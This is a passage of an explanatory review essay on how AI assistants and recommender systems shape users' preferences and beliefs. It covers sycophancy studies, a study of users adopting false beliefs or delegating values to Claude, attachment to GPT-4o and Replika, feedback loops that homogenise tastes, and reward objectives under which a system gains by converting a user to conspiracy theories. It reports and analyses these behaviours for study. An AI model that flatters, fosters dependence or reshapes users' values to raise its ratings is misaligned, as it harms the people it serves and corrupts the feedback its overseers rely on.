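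They also reanalysed the conversations from the three-week study of sycophancy. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. These differences are small, but the chatbots' behaviour probably caused them, because participants had not chosen their chatbot. Users seem to ask a chatbot for a definite position more often when it tends to take one, whether for or against them.

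When researchers trained models to give fewer verdicts, 200 crowdworkers still preferred the original models' answers. But when asked which answer would help them develop their own interpretation, they favoured the new models' answers. Developers would train quite different assistants depending on which question they asked raters.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude classified the conversations, which kept them private. The three risks studied were that a user talking to the assistant would come to believe something false, hand over her moral judgements to it, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect her own values.

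Severe examples of each risk appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a partner and seemed to send them unchanged.

Signs that the harm had actually happened were much rarer. About 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a false belief. Another 0.018%, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million, showed a user acting against their own values. Some of these users sent a message the assistant had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

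The researchers found no case in that week's data in which a user's moral judgement had clearly departed from her own values, but they stress that there may have been some. They could see only one conversation at a time and relied on users to say that something had gone wrong. This method is less likely to detect a change in someone's values the more complete the change is. A user who regrets a text message may come back and complain, but one who has fully adopted the assistant's view of her marriage has no reason to.

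Users' ratings have a similar weakness. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. The share fell below average only for the kinds of harm that users often noticed and regretted. Risky conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who chose to leave ratings may have changed too.

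Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such behaviour much. The model therefore did not strongly favour risky conversations, even though users approved of them, but it did little to discourage them either.

### Asking for a model back

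Some people become attached to a particular chatbot and object when its maker changes it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users who had liked GPT-4o's warmth reportedly found the new model colder and less sycophantic. Users of the companion app Replika had a similar experience in February 2023, when its maker abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children.

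*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on research on both events by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. They classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about losing a companion that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
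| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Any unpopular update would produce angry posts, so the rise in negativity is weak evidence of attachment. The content of the posts is stronger evidence, because users of both products described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else", and some longed for the company to bring it back. De Freitas cautions that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most, and that a word like "depressed" in a post is not a diagnosis.

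The users who wanted their old chatbot back thought the company that made it should act on their preference. Nobody could have wanted GPT-4o's particular manner before using it, so the product helped form that preference. The trial of warm and cold chatbots makes it plausible that a month of conversations can create some of this desire. We can't tell from the Reddit posts how much came from the chatbot and how much from other causes, such as having few friends offline. De Freitas suspects that both matter.

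The case is awkward for OpenAI because the warmth that people missed overlaps with the flattery it had been trying to reduce since April 2025. OpenAI could bring back the old manner, which users now say they want, though its own product may have created some of that desire. Refusing causes real distress to people who only used the product as offered. De Freitas does not consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, and says it can give people a sense of security. He worries that a company can take that security away overnight with an update.

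### What the studies measured, and for how long

| Study | Closest measure of a preference | Main subject | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, on quarrels | Wish to use the model again | Beliefs about who was right | After one reply or chat |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Whom to ask for advice | Feeling understood, social satisfaction | End of three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Wish for AI companionship | Attachment, mood, health | End of four weeks |
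| Akbulut and colleagues | Comfort asking chatbots or people for advice | Closeness, reliance, disclosure | Fifth session |
| Cheng and colleagues, on oracles | How people want an AI to respond | Reliance | Histories of up to about four years |
| Sharma and colleagues | Thumbs up or down | Delegation, false beliefs, regret | Within one conversation |
| Boles, on companion updates | Longing for the old chatbot | Mood in public posts | 30 days after the update |

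The studies with random assignment are short, and the longer donated histories have no comparison group. The donors handed over more decisions, but their message histories don't show whether this was because their assistants encouraged it, because the models became good enough to justify it, or because the donors had harder decisions to make.

The reported results of the longer trials also don't show what happens after people lose access to the chatbot. The closest evidence comes from the group in the trial by Kirk and colleagues that had a single conversation. A month later, the researchers found no effect on the wish for companionship. The conversation may never have changed that wish, or the effect may have faded by then.

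Short trials of chatbots, like those of recommendation feeds, can mislead about the long run. In later weeks, users seem to keep coming back to a warm chatbot but enjoy it less, so projecting their first-week enjoyment over a year would probably overestimate how happy they will be with it.

An effect that fades once the conversations stop can still matter, because most people with an assistant keep using it. A woman who talks to a flattering chatbot every evening for ten years could spend those years slightly less satisfied with her friends, even if the effect would have worn off a month after she stopped.

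## How the loop works when many people share one system

A listener who plays a jazz track to the end also changes what her music app plays to strangers. The app may offer the track to people with similar listening habits, and if they play it too, the app counts those plays as further evidence that such people like the track. Assistants do this on a larger scale, because millions of people may talk to one model trained partly on what earlier users wrote and preferred. A shared system can therefore make people more alike, and developers can mistake the system's past influence for independent agreement among its users.

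### Similar behaviour from unchanged tastes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each user picked one item per round, and ten new items appeared every round. Users knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy each item, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place had to be about 6.3 times as appealing as the one in first place for a user to pick it instead.

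The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew what every user would enjoy. They measured the similarity between two users by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people have each watched ten films, with five in common, they score 5/15, or 0.33. Some similarity is a good sign, since two jazz fans should probably both hear an excellent new jazz record, so the researchers measured how much more alike users behaved than they would have with the ideal recommender.

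When a recommender trained only once, users became slightly too similar, but the excess similarity then faded. When it retrained every round on everything users had chosen so far, the excess kept growing, with no matching gain in enjoyment. This happened with every recommender that learned from users' choices. Users who had become most like their nearest neighbour also tended to get less enjoyment. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a recommender that sums up each person in a few numbers may describe unusual tastes badly.

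Users' tastes did not change in this simulation, so the growing similarity came entirely from what the system put at the top of the list. A company that had only the logs could easily conclude that its users' tastes were converging. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to account for the recommender's influence raised enjoyment and reduced similarity.

### A small bias that comes back larger

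People's own judgements can shift too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from one group of people into a model and then into a second group. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder.

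| Who judged | Sets called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of 50 people | 53.1% |
| Model trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| Second group of 50, before seeing the model's answers | 49.9% |
| Second group, while seeing the model's answers | 56.3% on average |
| Second group, in the last of six blocks | 61.4% |

The second group had learned to see the faces as sadder. They weren't simply copying the model, because they answered each set before they saw its answer.

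The model exaggerated the bias because the first group's answers were noisy. Suppose 53% of the answers in a dataset are "sad", and the answers are unrelated to the faces. A model then does best by always predicting "sad", which is right 53% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on random labels with this lean, it called every set of faces sad. When they trained it on correct labels with the same lean added, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. A chatbot could exaggerate a taste in the same way. If raters pick the longer of two answers 53% of the time, a model that always gives the more popular kind of answer will always write long answers.

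A chain of only people did not amplify the bias. People who studied the first group's answers called 54.8% of sets sad, and a further group who saw those people's answers showed no detectable change. Participants who believed that the model's answers came from a person ended up calling 55.3% of sets sad, compared with 61.4% for those who knew the answers came from AI.

The researchers didn't retrain the model on the second group's answers, so they tested only one pass through the loop. They also didn't measure how long the bias lasted, and judging how sad a face looks isn't the same as expressing a preference. But they found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After viewing these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from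 32.4% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns didn't detectably shift.

A shared model can also spread good judgement. In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates about as much as a biased one distorted them, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

### Hearing one's own opinion as someone else's

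In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people, and learn them again in the next round of training. They hypothesize that if this loop continues, it will eventually leave a population confident in false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In their formal model, one AI and N - 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each takes a noisy measurement at every step. The AI also learns everyone's current estimate, and everyone hears the AI's. They combine estimates according to how confident each one is, where confidence means the inverse of the estimate's variance. The AI discounts people's confidence by a factor λ₁, and people discount the AI's by a factor λ₂:

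AI's confidence = its own evidence + λ₁ × (sum of everyone's previous confidence)

person's confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × (AI's previous confidence)

A belief that goes from the AI to the people and back again therefore returns with its confidence multiplied by (N - 1)λ₁λ₂. The group locks in on a false belief if

(N - 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both factors at 0.2, the product is 4, so each round trip quadruples the weight of the same old evidence. After five round trips, the first readings count 4⁵ = 1,024 times as much as they did at the start, and a new measurement hardly matters. The group becomes certain of whatever number the early errors produced. With both factors at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the old evidence loses weight with each round trip and the group finds the right answer. In the researchers' simulations, a product of 0.9 led to the true value, while all 15 runs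 with a product of 1.1 ended on a false value.

People go wrong because they count the same evidence twice. They treat the AI as an independent source when it is partly repeating what they told it. Someone who averaged only her own measurements would still eventually get the right answer.

With 100 people, lock-in only requires trust above 0.1 in both directions, and it would be almost unavoidable for a chatbot with 100 million users if trust stayed the same as the group grew. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups. If the AI averages people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N - 1) and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than themselves, however many of them there are. The result therefore depends heavily on how training pools people's judgements, and nobody has measured these trust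 factors for a real assistant. A personal model with a single user can also produce lock-in if λ₁λ₂ > 1, which requires at least one of the two to trust the other more than itself.

The model describes beliefs about a number with one true value. Preferences have no such value, since people can disagree about how long a chatbot's answers should be without anyone being wrong. The same double counting occurs with preferences, though. If people come to like bullet points because last year's chatbot used them, a developer who trains on this year's ratings will count that chatbot's influence as new evidence of what people want.

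Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played a trusted authority, which read everyone's opinions and reported a summary back to the group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic. In the run about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started divided, with an average near 0.5, and converged on about 0.9.

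This shows that language models can behave as the hypothesis predicts, but the setup made agreement likely. The simulated people were told to trust the authority and received no new facts about the topics. They were also copies of one model, so they may have started with the same leanings, which could partly explain an extreme consensus.

### Looking for the loop in chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 over a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts mentioned in each conversation and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. A set of messages scores close to 1 for diversity if its concepts come from distant branches and close to 0 if they are nearly the same. The main analysis covered only moral, political or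 religious concepts.

If models feed people's ideas back to them, users' messages should become less diverse over time. For these value-related concepts, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The second test checked whether the trend in diversity bent when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences, such as users' growing experience, change gradually, so a sudden bend would point to the new version. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. Other measures gave mixed results for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update. The researchers then followed the 1% of people who used the site most, adjusting for differences such as language and conversation length. All six measures of diversity were lower after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure narrowly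 missed significance (p = 0.07).

Even a real change in trend at each version switch wouldn't establish that the feedback loop caused it. Besides having learned from newer human data, a new version may write better code or refuse more requests, and people may then bring it different tasks. Qiu and colleagues think users could also have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other, which might explain part of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They don't know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations, and assume only that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. They call the result early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

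People's messages also don't fully show what they believe. Someone who asks a chatbot fewer moral questions may have settled them, or may be discussing them with her sister instead.

A company that runs a chatbot could test the hypothesis much better by randomly assigning users to a model that has learned from recent users or to one that hasn't, then comparing what the two groups say over the following months. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, much as Piccardi and colleagues rearranged feeds on X.

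### Variety between people and within one person

Giving everyone a personalised system may or may not reduce sameness, depending on which kind of variety one measures.

Half of a music service's listeners have tastes like Maya's and half have tastes like Tom's. Left to themselves, Maya plays 50% jazz, 40% pop and 10% folk, and Tom plays 50% folk, 40% pop and 10% jazz. One measure of a listener's range is the chance that two of their plays, picked at random, belong to different genres. This is 1 - (0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.58 for both Maya and Tom. One measure of the difference between them is the share of Maya's plays that would have to change genre to match Tom's mix, which is 40%.

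| Who or what chooses | Maya hears | Tom hears | Range within each | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listeners | Mostly jazz and pop | Mostly folk and pop | 0.58 | 40% |
| Generic system, always the most popular genre | Only pop | Only pop | 0 | 0% |
| Generic system, genres in proportion to their popularity | 40% pop, 30% jazz, 30% folk | The same | 0.66 | 0% |
| Personalised system, always the listener's favourite | Only jazz | Only folk | 0 | 100% |
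| Personalised system, genres in proportion to the listener's taste | Her own mix | His own mix | 0.58 | 40% |

With personalisation, Maya and Tom no longer get the same recommendations, because the system uses each person's history instead of everyone's. But if it always picks the most likely genre, it will play Maya only jazz even though she prefers it only mildly, just as the model in the face experiment turned a 53% lean towards "sad" into "sad" every time. A generic system can even widen her range by playing her the folk that Tom's half of the audience likes.

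The last row of the table keeps both kinds of variety, so personalisation doesn't have to narrow what anyone is served. But a developer who scores the system by how often it predicts Maya's next choice will prefer the row above. Always guessing jazz is right 50% of the time, while guessing in proportion to her taste is right only 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 42% of the time.

A chatbot with no information about its user tends to recommend the most likely option. An essay in Salon (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to recommend a Baskin-Robbins ice cream 100 times, posing as a different customer each time. ChatGPT suggested one of the two most popular flavours 96 times.

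Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, measured both kinds of variety in choices that AI agents made for people. In the first study, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 American users, and removing invalid answers left 42,003 pairs. The generic agent received no information about the user, while the personalised agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a summary of the user's posts. In the second study, 348 people picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and agents based on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number. The personalised agent in this study received a summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

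The researchers counted less popular choices as more distinctive. They measured range by how evenly choices were spread across topics and by how varied their appeal was. In the Facebook study, variety of appeal meant how much the personalities of the pages' followers differed. The table gives each agent's difference from the human baseline, roughly in standard deviations.

| Study and agent | Distinctiveness | Range of topics | Range of appeal |
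|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, generic | -0.21 | -0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook pages, personalised | -0.08 | -0.31 | -0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts, generic | -2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Films, books and podcasts, personalised | +0.74 | No clear difference | -0.18 |

In both studies, the personalised agent kept people more distinctive than the generic agent did, but gave each person a narrower range. In the second study, the personalised agent even chose less popular items than people chose for themselves. The generic agent's choices were by far the most conventional, but they covered more topics than people's own choices did, like those of the generic system that plays Maya some folk.

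The effects in the Facebook study are small, and its baseline is unusual. Users already followed both pages in every pair, so the researchers picked one at random to stand for the human choice. The study measures which kinds of pages the agent tends to choose among those a person already likes, and can't show whether it would introduce them to something new. The second study is more convincing because people made real selections from the same catalogue. Popularity is still an imperfect measure of difference between people, since two people could receive the same obscure films.

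Matz and colleagues also varied how the agents worked. Choices became narrower and more conventional when agents picked one item at a time instead of the whole list at once, and when they learned from a person's actual film choices instead of a general summary. With most of the personalised agents, people with unusually varied tastes were generally no more likely than others to get a varied selection. Agents that had seen a person's choices in the same field reflected these differences between people better, especially when they picked the whole list at once, even though their selections were narrower overall.

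No participant had to live with the agents' choices, so the studies don't show whether anyone's taste would have changed to match them. In ordinary use, those choices would become part of the user's history. After a month of only jazz, Maya's history would contain no pop, and an agent that learned from it would have no reason to play her any.

### What decides whether people grow alike

Filtering AI-written text out of the training data wouldn't fully break the loop, because people who use AI may already write and choose differently. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes this as a loop in which AI changes people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* reports some evidence of this in speech. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of talks and other recordings from before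 and after ChatGPT's release, and found that speakers used more of the words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous", after the release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot helped to write, but even those recordings would enter a new dataset as human speech.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a formal model of writers and their assistant to separate two of developers' decisions: whether everyone shares one assistant, and whether the assistant keeps learning from what its users write. Sharing one assistant may make each writer easier to understand but reduce variety across the population. PsyPost reports that a meta-analysis combining earlier studies also found that work people made with generative AI was more alike from person to person.

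Sharing a technology doesn't always make outcomes more alike. In the experimental market in *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated as buyers and sellers. The agents had much more information to work with than a chatbot asked to name an ice cream. Their outcomes were, if anything, more spread out than when people negotiated with each other, and the differences depended on who had written the instructions.

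*The social consequences of AI delegation* lists several measurable conditions, including how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how varied people's prompts are and how often people act on the advice. A thousand people who ask one model the same short question and follow its advice should become more alike than a thousand who write long instructions and ignore half the answers.

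People may also behave differently because they know that a shared model is learning from them. *Role Reversals* describes a study at Washington University in St. Louis using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Participants who thought their decisions would help train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even though this cost them money, because they wanted to teach it what was fair. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved. Their choices reflected how they thought an AI should treat people in general, but a developer could easily mistake those choices for what each participant wanted personally.

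## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Even if developers knew exactly what a user wants today, what she wanted last year, and how anything their system might say would change her, they would still have to decide which of those wants the system should serve. Suppose that last month Alice wanted her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food, but tonight she wants a burger. What she thinks in hindsight next year may not settle the matter, because it may depend on what the assistant does tonight.

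Often it doesn't matter which of a person's preferences count, since some, like wanting dinner delivered to the right address, stay the same however the person changes. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Developers then have to favour some of those states over others, and the researchers compare eight ways of doing so.

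### Eight choices of judge

The objectives all use a person's ratings of each step, as real-time reward does, and differ mainly in which version of the person gives the ratings.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person judges each step as they are at that step | Each moment belongs to whoever lives through it | Turning people into someone easier to please can pay |
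| Final reward | The person as they are at the end judges every step | People often understand things better afterwards | Any influence counts as good if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start judges every step | Changing the person doesn't change the judge | It can hold people to old preferences, or make them miserable for the sake of those preferences |
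| Natural-shift reward | Whoever the person would have been by then under inaction judges each step, averaged over the possibilities | People can still change by themselves | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system must leave the person's development as it would have been under inaction | It rules out influence altogether | The system may have almost nothing left to do |
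| Myopic reward | The person as they are now judges the next step only | Changing later judgements brings no gain | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person judges every step | It works if developers choose well | Someone has to choose, and the best policy may move the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version must give the policy at least as high a total as inaction | No version does worse than without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |

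The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability, which is the condition in the table. If several policies meet it, the system picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues took the condition from game theory, where a deal has to leave each participant at least as well off as walking away would.

Many developers already use something close to one of these objectives without having chosen it. In ordinary RLHF, an annotator compares two answers after reading both. If an answer's confident tone has persuaded her by the last line, she judges the whole answer from that persuaded state, much as in final reward. But training usually raises the score of only the next reply, so it also resembles myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues give both readings, the first if each word counts as a step and the second if each whole reply does.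 They add that real reward models mix judgements from many people in many states of mind. The result is closest to a privileged reward that doesn't represent any one person's judgement.

### Bob under each objective

Exposure to conspiracy theories turns Bob into a believer, and a policy's score depends heavily on which of his preferences are used to judge it. In his natural state, he gives 10 to each step of being left alone and -100 to each exposure. As a believer, he gives -100 to each step of being left alone and 100 to each exposure. The two simplest policies score as follows over three steps (one for myopic reward).

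| Objective | Leave Bob alone | Expose Bob | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 | 100 | Expose |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Expose |
| Initial, if he starts natural | 30 | -300 | Leave alone |
| Initial, if he starts as a believer | -300 | 300 | Expose |
| Natural-shift | 30 | -300 | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | 30 | Ruled out | Leave alone |
| Myopic, while he is natural | 10 | -100 | Leave alone |
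| Myopic, while he is a believer | -100 | 100 | Expose |
| Privileged, natural Bob judges | 30 | -300 | Leave alone |
| Privileged, believing Bob judges | -300 | 300 | Expose |
| ParetoUD | Allowed | Natural Bob objects | Leave alone |

The best policies in the last column are the ones that Carroll and colleagues list for this example.

Final reward favours changing Bob's preferences even more than real-time reward does. Under real-time reward, exposing Bob is worthwhile only over a horizon of three or more steps. Under final reward, it is the best choice even over one step. Once the exposure makes Bob a believer, his new preferences are used to judge everything that happened, and natural Bob's objection no longer counts. A single exposure therefore scores 100, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

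Hindsight is often a good guide to which preferences should count. A girl who resents her piano practice may be grateful for it at twenty. But under final reward, which uses the preferences a person ends up with, a teacher who taught her to hear music better would score the same as one who wore her down until she said she was grateful.

### Holding people to what they used to want

Initial reward, which counts only the preferences Bob had at the start, looks safe if he starts in his natural state, in which he doesn't want the conspiracy theories. If he starts as a believer, the best policy keeps him one. Even if some chance event returned him to his natural state, the system would convert him again, because it would still be serving the preferences he started with. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because as long as the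 system keeps him a believer, he will keep telling the engineers to carry on.

A more everyday example uses a version of *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen, in which a person and a robot cook together. Each finished dish earns 25 points. The player also gets up to one point of enjoyment each time she puts an onion in a pot or delivers a plate, depending on which job she likes. Doing a job makes her like it more. Every dish takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loves adding onions can get three extra points per dish, while one who loves delivering plates can get only one.

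Suppose she starts out caring only about plates. Under initial reward, the robot has a reason to stop her from potting even one onion, because that would leave her liking the two jobs equally. She might then take up onion work, which has no value under her original preferences. Under real-time or final reward, the robot has a reason to block the plates until she gives up, starts on the onions and comes to enjoy them. These are worked scenarios, not results from real players, but they show that a robot trying to please someone can have a reason to get in her way under either kind of objective.

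Natural-shift reward partly fixes lock-in. If Bob starts as a believer, it favours exposing him once more and then stopping, because without the system he would be back in his natural state by the second step. This depends on people recovering by themselves, so it wouldn't help someone whose bad habits would have lasted even without the system.

### The writer's curse

An initial preference can also lead a system to change the person who holds it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing to pursue it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

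Under initial reward, the assistant should push Derek into poetry and keep him at it, because the ambitious Derek approves of every step. The poet he becomes rates each of those steps at -10. Changing Derek's preferences is part of the best plan here, even though the system is serving his original ones. The researchers point out that one can build similar cases in which the person ends up arbitrarily unhappy.

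Natural-shift reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the ambitious Derek judges every step. Myopic reward also favours the push, since he wants it now. Final reward instead favours a plan that keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops, so that his ambition returns in time for him to look back on his years of misery with approval.

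Privileged reward doesn't help developers choose between the two Dereks, because the policy that either one would rate best produces the other. The ambitious Derek's best policy turns him into the unhappy poet, and the poet's best policy leaves him ambitious and unpublished.

A system that optimizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because this objective counts his unhappiness while he is living through it. The system avoids the bad outcome with Derek but causes it with Bob. Optimizing initial reward has the opposite results, at least if Bob starts in his natural state. Under constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD, the system leaves both men alone, but it would also leave alone many people who could use some help.

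Requiring every self to agree doesn't always lead to inaction, however. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the assistant could talk Taylor into either. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to push Taylor in either direction, but it doesn't determine which. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods for sharing gains fairly among people might help to choose.

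People could also disagree about whether pushing Derek is a mistake. He wanted to write poems whether or not they made him happy, and someone who thinks the poems matter could say that the assistant did what he asked. Philosophers have long debated the underlying question of what makes a life go well.

### Past wants and future regrets

Parfit discussed someone who had always wanted to be a poet and then changed his mind. Most people would probably say that the old ambition gives him no reason to write poems now. Pettigrew (2018) describes a similar case in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but has lost all interest in music and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. It would be odd to tell her to join the band because she had wanted it for longer.

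If past desires lapse like this, initial reward gets worse with time, since the preferences it serves grow older. Yet some wishes seem meant to outlast a change of mind. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity after he retires. He wants to sign, even though he knows that by then he will want the money to go to his children. Fernando would be signing because he expects to change, whereas Blandine never asked anyone to hold her to music. Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests is like Fernando's agreement, which is one reason it is hard to dismiss as out of date.

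According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit also considered it impossible in practice to assess a life from outside time, because every evaluation comes from a person at some particular moment. His "present-aim theory" makes it rational to act on one's present aims, without giving special weight to future ones. Initial reward resembles this when the system starts, but it keeps the initial judge fixed, whereas a person who follows the theory can update her aims over time.

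Looking ahead can be just as difficult. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. Suppose her ratings would be:

| | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 4 | 6 |
| If she stays single | 7 | 5 |

She will envy the other life whichever she chooses. Bykvist's answer is to count only how she feels about each life while she is leading it. That leaves the 4 she gives married life when married and the 5 she gives single life when single, so she should stay single, even though she will then wish she had married.

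This view would rule out making Derek a poet, because he hates that life while leading it. It seems to favour converting Bob, because he is delighted with his life as a believer. Carroll and colleagues object that such a view assumes we can trust the judgements of future selves, which is doubtful if someone else has shaped them. Bykvist was writing about what a person should choose for herself. Someone considering marriage may misjudge her future feelings, but she usually isn't being steered by a system that scores better if she ends up satisfied.

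### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew proposes a compromise. He had spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and had watched friends become parents and come to value time with their children above time with him and their other friends. He treats a person as a kind of collective, made up of past, present and future selves with different values, and averages what an outcome is worth to each of them:

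value of an outcome = sum of (weight of each self × its rating of the outcome)

where the weights add up to 1. He applies this only to values. For beliefs, he would use the present self's best estimate, because all the selves want the truth and none can complain if the latest evidence decides. A self could complain if its values counted for nothing.

His example is Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now, but knows that the job would probably teach her to value conformity more. With invented ratings, and a past self who disliked following rules even more than Aneri does today, her choice might look like this:

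| Self | Conservation | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 4 | 1 |
| Present | 7 | 3 |
| Future, in that job | 7 | 8 |
| Average with equal weights | 6 | 4 |
| Average with weights 0, 0.1 and 0.9 | 7 | 7.5 |

Conservation is favoured if each self's preferences get equal weight, and police work is favoured if future preferences get nearly all the weight. Weighting changes the question from which self should decide to how much each self should count. This is some progress because it allows answers between the extremes.

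The main objection is that the selves may not rate things on the same scale. In standard decision theory, doubling all of someone's ratings doesn't change what she prefers, even when she chooses between gambles. If Aneri the police officer uses bigger numbers and rates her job at 16 instead of 8, the equal-weight average for police rises to 6.7, which reverses the decision. No choice she makes as a police officer could show whether 8 or 16 is the right number to compare with her present 7. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to ways of finding a common scale.

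The same problem affects anyone who defends real-time reward by arguing that if Bob's numbers are right, converting him must be right too. Natural Bob could strengthen his objection to -10,000, so that no later enjoyment could outweigh it. Believing Bob could then raise his rating. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that the escalation would never end.

Averaging can also give different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl, Sophie. At every point in the next ten years, he would value being her parent at 2 and not being her parent at 1, so he should adopt. The answer changes if we split "being her parent" into two outcomes, one where Sophie is an introvert and one where she is an extrovert. As he forms a view of which she is, he comes to value having that kind of child,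 and his ratings of the two outcomes swing between 6 and -10. Averaging over the same selves with equal weights then gives adoption a value of 0, less than the 1 for not adopting, so he should not adopt.

Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail that no past, present or future self would care about any further detail. A person making one big decision might manage a rough version of this, but an assistant would need to know everything its user might ever come to care about.

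Weights raise another problem when a system can affect who a person's future selves are. Suppose a system gives believing Bob a weight of w and natural Bob the rest. Over three steps, exposing Bob to the conspiracy theories is worth 300w - 300(1 - w), and leaving him alone is worth 30, because he would then remain natural Bob. Exposure wins if w is above 0.55. A system that gives the future self slightly more weight than the present one therefore has a reason to create a future self who approves of the exposure. Carroll and colleagues also suspect that weights may count some things twice, since natural Bob's horror at the conspiracy theories may already include his view of how much a believing Bob should matter.

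### Preferences that nobody has yet

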